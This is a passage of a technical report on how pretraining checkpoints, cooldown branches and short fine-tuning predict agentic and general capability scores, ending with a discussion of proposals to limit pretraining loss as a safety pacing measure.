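If the developer runs more than one of these branches, small differences between their scores could easily be due to chance. Two branches that score around 43 per cent on the stricter set would have to differ by nearly 5 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Comparing their answers question by question would detect a somewhat smaller difference.

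## OctoThinker: cooldown branches followed by reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained can take a multiple-choice biology test, but it often can't take a test of agentic skill, the ability to use tools to carry out a task with many steps. One widely used test of agentic skill, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug reports, mostly from Python projects. The model works through a harness, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the output. The model has to find the faulty code and submit a fix that passes the project's tests. A model that can program may still fail because it writes commands in the wrong format, stops too early or repeats itself.

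### Why pretrained models fail agent tests

In the Nvidia study *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six pretrained models on SWE-bench Verified without post-training. Five solved nothing, although their post-trained versions solve between 39 and 81 per cent of the tasks. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2 per cent, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six.

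Much of the problem is format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the harness to models that only continue text. Its method, ASAP, shows the model the first three steps of another model's attempt and lets it continue. ASAP gives one hint if the model submits without editing anything, and another if the model keeps repeating a command. On a sample of 100 tasks, the pretrained Qwen 3.5 35B solved 33 per cent when the steps used simple headings and tags, but only 4 per cent when they used JSON, a strict data format.

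Post-trained models still did much better. The table gives percentages of attempts on SWE-bench Verified. The base models used ASAP and the post-trained ones used an ordinary harness.

| | Qwen 3.5 35B, base | Qwen 3.5 35B, post-trained | MiMo V2.5, base | MiMo V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
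| Submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended without changing the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models could often edit and test code, but they were bad at recovering from a failed test and at finishing. Their scores were less than 4 points apart, while those of their post-trained versions were 25 points apart, so the base scores were of little use for predicting how much post-training would add. Some of that difference may come from the harness. Yu and colleagues list the same post-trained Qwen model at 69.2 per cent, 20 points higher than in this table.

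### Three branches and the same reinforcement learning

If base scores are unreliable, a developer can give each branch some post-training before testing it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with several cooldown branches in *OctoThinker*, though they tested mathematics, not tool use. They wanted to know why reinforcement learning worked so much better on Alibaba's Qwen models than on Meta's Llama models. Each model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem, and training made the correct ones more likely. Llama 3.2 3B tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself up to the length limit, and its scores hardly improved.

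The team prepared Llama models for reinforcement learning in two stages.

1. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on another 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Nearly three quarters of this data was mathematical web text.
2. They split each model into three branches and trained each branch on 20 billion tokens, while the learning rate fell to a tenth along a cosine curve. All the branches shared 70 per cent of their data, mostly mathematical web text with some instruction data. The other 30 per cent was long solutions that include self-checking and backtracking (the long branch), mostly short solutions (the short branch), or a mixture (the hybrid branch).

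OctoThinker then applied the same reinforcement learning to the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter branches. The table shows the average percentage score on four mathematical tests before reinforcement learning.

| Model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.3 | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| After the constant-rate stage | 15.3 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| Long branch | 16.1 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
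| Hybrid branch | 21.1 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| Short branch | 21.6 | 25.5 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues report the reinforcement learning results as curves and in words. At 1 billion parameters, the long branch finished slightly behind the other two, as expected from its base score. At 3 billion, it finished slightly ahead of them and level with Qwen 2.5 3B, even though its base score was the lowest of the three. The other branches fell behind mainly on the harder problems.

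The base scores therefore predicted the large improvement over the original Llama, but not which 3-billion-parameter branch would end up best, probably because the base tests suited short solutions. The long branch's biggest deficit was on GSM8K, where it scored 56 per cent and the hybrid branch scored 64. Reinforcement learning let the models write longer answers, and the long branch wrote the longest. Two model sizes are not much evidence, but a developer who kept only the branch with the best base score would have discarded the best 3-billion-parameter model.

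The 3-billion-parameter branches scored 2 to 6 points higher than the constant-rate model. Every branch also switched to a new data mixture, so these gains combine the effects of the cooldown and the new data.

In another experiment, the team applied the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints taken after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of one run. The 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints had scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. The run followed a cosine schedule, so the learning rate at 70 billion tokens was still about 29 per cent of its peak. The later checkpoint's advantage could come from more data, a lower learning rate or both.

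Reinforcement learning can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to a branch's skill. In early trials, models trained on long solutions suddenly began writing much longer answers, and their scores dropped. Wang and colleagues fixed this by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens. A developer who kept the original settings could have concluded that long solutions were bad training data. A fixed post-training recipe therefore compares branches fairly only if training stays stable on all of them.

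### EvoLM's comparison of finished and unfinished models

A branch may also differ from its raw checkpoint in ways that appear only after fine-tuning. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters to study how each training stage affects the next. They fully decayed the learning rate in every model because they suspected that comparing intermediate checkpoints would be misleading.

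To check, they trained separate models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with its own full schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. The last two columns show how many of the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, each model solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

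| Model | Base tests, before fine-tuning | MATH level 1, after fine-tuning | MATH level 2, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full schedule | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, full schedule | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

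At 40 billion tokens, the two models were 0.3 points apart on the base tests, in which a model picks the likeliest ending or answer. After fine-tuning, the model with the full schedule solved nearly twice as many of the level 1 problems. A tiny cooldown gap on a simple test can therefore accompany a large gap in problem-solving after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues did not cool the intermediate checkpoints, so they can't say how much of the difference a cooldown branch would have recovered. All the models scored below 4 per cent on a single attempt, so the comparison covers only models that are very weak at mathematics.

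The rest of the study contains more evidence against forecasting from base tests. When the team continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, its scores on general base tests gradually fell, though replaying some earlier data limited the loss. But its accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning rose from about 5 per cent with 2 billion tokens of that text to 12 per cent with 32 billion.

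Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model had trained on more of the mathematical text. Without that text, reinforcement learning left the model worse on several measures than fine-tuning alone had. A branch taken before the relevant data is introduced may therefore gain little from post-training, even if the finished model will gain a lot.

Longer general pretraining also had uneven effects. Qi and colleagues doubled general pretraining from 80 to 160 billion tokens, kept the later stages the same, and measured accuracy by taking the most common of 16 answers. After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 13.2 to 26.4 per cent, while a 1-billion-parameter model's stayed at about 14 per cent. Branches from the smaller model would not have predicted the larger model's gain.

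Repeated attempts can give some idea of what reinforcement learning might achieve. In EvoLM, reinforcement learning mainly helped the model solve problems more often that it could already solve occasionally. After several passes over the training problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell. If agentic tasks behave similarly, a branch's score over many attempts is more informative than its score on one. Under ASAP, the pretrained Qwen3 30B solved 7.4 per cent of tasks per attempt but 24.2 per cent in at least one of eight attempts. However, EvoLM did not test tool use, and longer or different training could teach new skills.

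### Agent tasks as exam questions

Developers can also test a base model for agentic skill without post-training, by turning parts of agent tasks into questions it can answer. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) builds such questions from successful attempts by people and AI agents. For example, the model might be given a bug report and the first steps of an attempt to fix the bug. It then picks the best plan for the next step from several options, or writes the next command, which must match the original exactly. In other questions, the model has to locate a bug, choose a patch that works or plan the installation of a program. Most prompts begin with three solved examples, so the model can copy the answer format. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on online research.

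Some of the wrong options are plans from later steps of the same attempt, some are patches that failed to fix the bug, and some are correct answers that a language model has made wrong, for example by leaving out a step.

APTBench scores track later agent performance much better than general tests. Qin, Xi and colleagues point to six models that scored between 86 and 88 per cent on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten pairs of base and post-trained models, measuring how closely the two rankings agreed (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Agreement was 0.88 for APTBench's software questions, 0.09 for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and −0.39 for HumanEval.

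When Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the software questions, they judged 43 per cent invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or another option was just as good. In one question, two options were the same sentence, but only one was marked correct. The average score may still rank models well, because stronger models tend to do better on all kinds of questions. But a developer can't tell from a score of 50 per cent on such a test whether a branch has crossed a threshold in real agent tasks.

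Ranking branches of one run is also harder than ranking models from different companies, which differ much more. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), another Nvidia study, tracked several base-model measures during mid-training on software data. All of them improved, but they didn't match results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide decisions. In one test, the model had to reconstruct a file from its edit history. A model trained on 500 billion tokens rebuilt 27 per cent of the files exactly. Another, trained on 10 billion tokens, half of them edit histories and similar data, rebuilt 30 per cent, so the test mostly measured how much the model had been trained on that task.

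Yu and colleagues built a stricter test from whole attempts. They replay a successful attempt, run the project's tests after each code change, and find the first change that fixes the bug. The base model takes over just before that change, and a task counts as solved if any of the model's continuations passes the tests. With 16 continuations per task, on tasks from a different benchmark, the ranking of the ten models agreed with their post-trained ranking at 0.95. The test measures whether a branch can finish a repair that another model has nearly completed, which is easier than doing the whole task.

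### Adding agent transcripts late in training

Qin, Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring agentic skill before and after a cooldown. They applied ASAP to nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. After general pretraining, the learning rate fell while the model trained on better data, which included questions and instructions but no agent transcripts. The next stage added transcripts and lengthened the training passages from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Two further stages lengthened them again.

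| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified, solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| End of the cooldown stage, no agent transcripts | 10.15% |
| Two thirds through the first stage with transcripts | 22.95% |
| End of that stage | 27.30% |
| End of all pretraining | 30.65% |

During the cooldown stage, the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 80 to 97 per cent, but by the end only 36 per cent of attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code. In the last third of the stage, the average score on ordinary tests rose by 2.3 points and the agent score by 0.7. The cooldown and its instruction data seem to have taught the model to use the interface more than to solve the tasks.

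The 17-point rise in the next stage is not all due to the transcripts. The tasks often needed longer text than the model had trained on before, so training on longer passages would have helped too.

The benefit of agent data is usually smaller after models receive the same fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning on agent tasks teaches some of the same skills. Singhal and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of software data, with or without agent transcripts, and then gave both versions and the original model the same full fine-tuning. The original solved 59.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, the version trained without transcripts solved 60.5 per cent, and the version trained with them solved 63.5 per cent. The learning rate was constant during this mid-training, so the gains did not come from a cooldown.

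Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, found a larger effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 42.1 per cent with fine-tuning alone and 54.4 per cent when the same fine-tuning followed 40 billion tokens of mid-training. The mid-training combined a falling learning rate with 10 billion tokens based on agent transcripts and 30 billion of other text and code. The 12-point gain can't be attributed to the transcripts because no version was trained only on the other text and code. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that mid-training a model to fill in missing code added 2.8 to 5.3 points with post-training held fixed. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a larger Qwen model's score rose from 50.3 to over 61 per cent during 2,000 steps of training on transcripts.

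None of these studies compared cooled and uncooled copies of the same checkpoint given the same agent data and fine-tuning, so the effect of the learning rate alone on agentic skill is still unknown. They do show that a branch cooled on ordinary text lacks training that could add several points, and sometimes more than ten, even after fine-tuning.

### What a short fine-tuning step adds

Most of the shortfall comes from skipping post-training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of their base models in the same way for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens, which is 8 per cent of the tokens in one of LLM-jp's first-phase cooldowns. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

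| Model | Base model, ordinary harness | After short fine-tuning | Public post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.0% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

Short fine-tuning put the models in the right order and brought them within 7 to 10 points of the released versions. The gaps are approximate because the public scores come from different harnesses. All three were finished base models, and an early branch that has never seen agent data may gain less.

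Short fine-tuning can limit a model's performance more on harder tasks. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on either 33 or 100 billion tokens. The longer training raised its SWE-bench Verified score only from 71.3 to 72.9 per cent, but nearly doubled its score on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, from 6.4 to 11.7. A fine-tuning length chosen on ordinary bug reports may therefore be too short for long autonomous projects.

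The choice of harness can matter as much as the length of fine-tuning. After the shorter fine-tuning, the same model scored 71.3 per cent in the team's usual harness and between 48 and 60 in five others. Mid-training on 65 billion tokens of software data and transcripts raised the score by 0.6 points in the usual harness and by an average of 8.6 in the others. A test in one unfamiliar harness could therefore badly underestimate a branch, and a real difference between branches could be missed if they are compared only in a harness they know well.

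For a test of agentic skill, a developer should include agent transcripts in the cooldown if the finished model will train on them, and give every branch the same short fine-tuning. Whether the branch needs a cooldown before that fine-tuning is a separate question. The developer should still leave a margin when comparing the result with a danger threshold. If the threshold is 40 per cent and a branch scores 33 per cent after short fine-tuning, a gap like those in Yu and colleagues' table would mean fuller post-training could already bring the model to or past the threshold.

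## The Tohoku experiments on fine-tuning without a cooldown

A developer who plans to fine-tune a branch before testing it might do better to skip the cooldown. For *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues at Tohoku University and the company SB Intuitions pretrained models with and without a cooldown, then fine-tuned all of them. The models without a cooldown mostly scored lower before fine-tuning but higher after it.

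### Six pairs of models

The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. In one version of each, the rate stayed at that peak to the end of the run, while in another it stayed there for three quarters of the run and then fell linearly to zero. The team fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, at a range of learning rates. For each model, they chose the fine-tuning rate that did best on AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to judge whether an answer beats a reference answer.

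Some runs included mid-training on Ai2's OLMo 2 mixture between pretraining and fine-tuning. In these runs, both versions of the model used a constant learning rate in pretraining, and only one lowered it during mid-training. These pairs are the closest the experiments come to comparing a raw checkpoint with a cooldown branch trained on the same number of tokens.

The table gives average scores in per cent. The tests before and after fine-tuning were different, so the two versions can be compared only at the same stage.

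| Parameters and training tokens | Before, constant rate | Before, cooled | After, constant rate | After, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 350 billion tokens | 58.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 60.7 | 62.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion tokens | 66.3 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| 1 billion, 350 billion + 150 billion mid-training | 42.1 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
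| 1 billion, 2 trillion + 500 billion mid-training | 43.7 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 32.3 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion + 225 billion mid-training | 62.4 | 64.5 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

The uncooled model scored higher in all six pairs, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, though each pair comes from single runs. The lead depends on how far the learning rate falls during the cooldown. In the first row, a model whose cooldown stopped at a tenth of its peak rate scored 54.1 after fine-tuning, only 0.3 points below the uncooled model.

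The results on individual tests are less one-sided than the averages. MMLU is the test here most similar to an exam on hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning, each version scored higher on it in three of the six pairs, and the cooled model scored higher in both pairs at 8 billion parameters. The largest average lead, in the last row, comes almost entirely from one test.

| 8-billion-parameter model after mid-training and fine-tuning | Constant rate | Cooled |
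|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 34.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| AGIEval (exams for people) | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 64.1 | 68.6 |

Without GSM8K, the cooled model would have led by half a point. The 20-point gap on GSM8K is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it may not reflect lost skill. Before fine-tuning, the two models had scored 52.8 and 53.9, with eight worked examples in the prompt instead of one. Both were fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, 0.000001, so heavy damage would be surprising. The team chose that rate by AlpacaEval, and another might have been better for the cooled model's mathematics.

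### Sharpness

Yano and colleagues explain their results by sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current position. They measure it by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. If the weights are at a minimum and the curvature in one direction is h, moving them a distance d in that direction raises the loss by about ½hd².

Suppose a cooled model has a loss of 2.00 on general text and a curvature of 6, while the raw checkpoint has a loss of 2.05 and a curvature of 2. Fine-tuning then moves both by 0.2:

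$$\text{cooled: } 2.00+\tfrac12\times 6\times 0.2^2=2.12$$

$$\text{raw: } 2.05+\tfrac12\times 2\times 0.2^2=2.09$$

The cooled model had the lower loss before fine-tuning but the higher loss afterward. If fine-tuning had moved the weights by only 0.1, the cooled model would still have had the lower loss, at 2.03 compared with 2.06.

A cooldown can increase sharpness because a high learning rate keeps the weights out of narrow parts of the valley. In plain gradient descent, each step at rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηh, where h is the valley's curvature. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the floor and lands further from it than the last, so the weights can't stay there. Lowering η raises this limit and lets them settle in sharper places. Nobody has proved that language models trained with AdamW obey the limit, but the Tohoku measurements fit it.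 The cooled 1-billion-parameter models were two to three times as sharp as the uncooled one.

Across the seven schedules the team tried at that size, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. With so few schedules, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same rise in two models that other teams had trained with WSD, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). They added random noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. The change stayed roughly constant through the stable phase and grew sharply during the cooldown. When they fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints, the loss of general skills also jumped when the cooldown began. They caution that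 this evidence is correlational.

Rofin and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate in fine-tuning preserves more of a model's general skills, even when the model learns the new data equally well. The rates chosen in the Tohoku experiments without mid-training partly fit this finding. At 8 billion parameters, a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003 worked best for the uncooled model, and 0.0001 worked best for the model whose learning rate had been cooled to zero. A developer who fine-tunes both versions at 0.0003 would put the cooled one at a disadvantage.

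### Shorter cooldowns and longer training

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the cooldown in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code. A cooldown lasting 20 per cent of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but the shortest they tried, 5 per cent, gave the best tradeoff between learning code and retaining performance on general text. The EPFL rule of 20 per cent may therefore make the cooldown too long for a branch that will be heavily fine-tuned.

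Watts and colleagues also changed sharpness without removing the cooldown. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This steers the weights towards flatter regions of the loss but roughly doubles the compute per step. They gave the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model 50 billion tokens of mid-training with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on general tests and the AdamW model 43.2. The SAM model's general scores then dropped 31 per cent less than the AdamW model's after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35 per cent less after Tülu 3, but there was no improvement after music data. This is better evidence that sharpness causes forgetting than a comparison of schedules, because the data and the learning rate were the same.

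Forgetting matters most when the test covers something other than the fine-tuning data. A branch fine-tuned to use software tools could forget some biology while becoming a better agent, so a developer may need separate fine-tuned copies to test biology knowledge and agent skills.

Long training can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from a single run of OLMo-1B, an earlier Ai2 model. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval and about 2 points lower on general tests than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint.

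The later checkpoint also had a lower learning rate, so the cooldown could explain the drop. Rofin and colleagues favour that explanation. But Springer and colleagues also trained small models for different lengths, each with its own cosine schedule down to zero, and the models trained longer still lost more during fine-tuning. So the final learning rate can't be the whole cause, although a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low rates.

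A developer who cools and fine-tunes a branch every trillion tokens could therefore see the scores level off while the underlying model is still improving. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on tokens per parameter, that model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

### Which checkpoint to fine-tune

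For a capability test, the base model with the best scores may not be the one that shows the most skill after fine-tuning. Cooldowns are one reason, and other pretraining settings can be another. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the peak learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The best of its nine pretrained models was not always the best after fine-tuning on reasoning problems.

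To find the most anyone could get from the current weights, the developer should fine-tune both the raw checkpoint and the cooled one, and use the higher score if it holds up on fresh tasks. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) recommends that developers release their weights and optimizer state from before the cooldown, because these are more useful for later training. To forecast the finished model instead, the developer should give the branch a cooldown if that model will have one, even if this lowers the branch's score after fine-tuning by a few points.

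The evidence for fine-tuning from the raw checkpoint is mixed. In EvoLM, fully cooled models solved more competition problems after fine-tuning than intermediate checkpoints did. Those models had trained on at most 40 billion tokens, and sensitivity to fine-tuning grows with training, so a cooldown may have harmed them less than it would harm models trained for longer.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group found no reversal in their WSM experiment either. Their averaged model still outperformed the cooled one after fine-tuning. This need not contradict the Tohoku results, since the averaged checkpoints were trained at a constant learning rate, and their average may avoid the sharp region that a cooldown reaches. But they compared only these two models after fine-tuning, so their result does not show how the raw checkpoint would have done.

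### Larger models and reinforcement learning

A short search found no published matched comparison of raw and cooled checkpoints after fine-tuning for a model much larger than 8 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports only base-model scores for its 72-billion-parameter model before and after a cooldown of 14.2 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while HellaSwag fell from 81.4 to 80.6. Fine-tuning both checkpoints the same way would extend the Tohoku comparison to a model nine times as large.

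Reinforcement learning might reduce the raw checkpoint's advantage, because it seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to pretraining checkpoints and found that scores on six general tests held up, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them. Sharpness should matter less if less knowledge is at risk. In the same study, checkpoints that solved more problems at least once in several attempts before reinforcement learning also did so afterward. A developer could count the problems that raw and cooled copies solve this way before reinforcement learning, for an early hint of which will do better after it.

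Some evidence even favours the cooled copy, which has a lower loss. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a lower pretraining loss predicted better play by chess models after reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. But most of the drop in loss during a cooldown comes from removing noise rather than from learning more, so it may not bring the same benefit. Yano and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and Watts and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open question.

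### Equal scores before further training

Two branches with equal scores after fine-tuning can still respond differently to the next stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint six times at 49 billion tokens and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source. The sources included web text, mathematics and safety text, which described harmful requests along with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general skills.

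The researchers next trained the copies on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59 per cent accuracy, but the share of harmful requests refused fell by 16.9 points for the web-text copy and 6.1 for the safety-text copy.

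The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same safety text and filtered web text. On one set of harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell by 34.8 points for the copy that saw the safety text last, compared with 50.7 points for the copy that saw it first. The effect nearly disappeared when they added the 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion, where they made up only 0.0125 per cent of training. A typical cooldown makes up a much larger share, so changing its data could still matter in a long run.

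These differences are in refusals, and the study does not show that skills diverge in the same way. They still affect any hazard test that a model can refuse. A developer who uses a short fine-tuning step in place of full post-training can't assume that two branches with equal scores before that step will still have equal scores after it.

### Raw, averaged and cooled checkpoints compared

The most useful missing experiment would train two copies of one stable-phase checkpoint on the same data, one at a constant learning rate and one with a cooldown. The constant-rate run would provide a raw checkpoint and an average of its checkpoints. These two models and the cooled-down model would then get the same fine-tuning. Published studies have already compared each pair of these three types, but on different models.

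| Pair given the same fine-tuning | Largest model tested | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and cooled | 8 billion parameters | Raw ahead by 1.4 and 2.5 points (Yano and colleagues) |
| Averaged and cooled | 16.3 billion, 1.4 billion active | Averaged ahead by 1.2 points (Tian and colleagues) |
| Raw and averaged | 150 billion, 15 billion active | Averaged ahead, but gains varied between models (*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*) |
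| All three from one checkpoint | None found | – |
| Any pair, with reinforcement learning | None found | – |

ByteDance nearly covers all three. It fine-tuned original and averaged weights after about 16 trillion tokens of stable training, and again after another trillion tokens with a cosine cooldown. Because the cooled models also trained on a trillion more tokens, differences between them and the uncooled models can't be attributed to the cooldown alone.

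The developer should choose a fine-tuning rate separately for each of the three models, using practice tasks similar to the final test. The final test should include agentic tasks and specialist knowledge, which could favour different starting points. Trying three rates with two random seeds each would take 18 fine-tuning runs across the three models. If each run were as long as LLM-jp-4's supervised fine-tuning (10.8 billion tokens), the total would be 194 billion tokens, slightly less than one of that project's first-phase cooldowns. If the data stays unchanged, the main run can serve as the constant-rate copy, so the only other training needed is the cooldown. Repeating the comparison with reinforcement learning would take more compute, but it would be closer to how developers finish their models.

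## Loss limits and test schedules at frontier developers

Whether a company measures a raw checkpoint or a cooled one could also affect when it has to stop training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how low their models' pretraining loss may go. Because a cooldown lowers the loss, a cooled checkpoint could fall below such a limit while the raw checkpoint from the same run is still above it.

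### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this metric measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves tasks.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news's summary of the post, lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing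 groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to the summary.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 per year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

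Some of that acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured it. A post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the blogger doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The company also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. If a model's total loss on a file is 700 with either tokenizer, its loss per token is 0.70 when the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.78 when it is split into 900. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference.

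METR's staff were mostly positive about the idea. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Equal loss, unequal skill

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the main one being that it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

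His evidence includes OpenAI's published losses, which he compared with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give the same figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
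| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with a smaller spread in scores (130, 133 and 140).

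Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. For a raw checkpoint, even the lower bound is weak, because a cooldown would reduce the loss further.

He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share part of this concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could add other limits later.

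Their other main concern is what they call overhang. While a limit holds, companies would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use, and could catch up very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. A run held at a constant learning rate also has a small overhang, because anyone with the checkpoint can get the cooldown's drop in loss with a few per cent more training.

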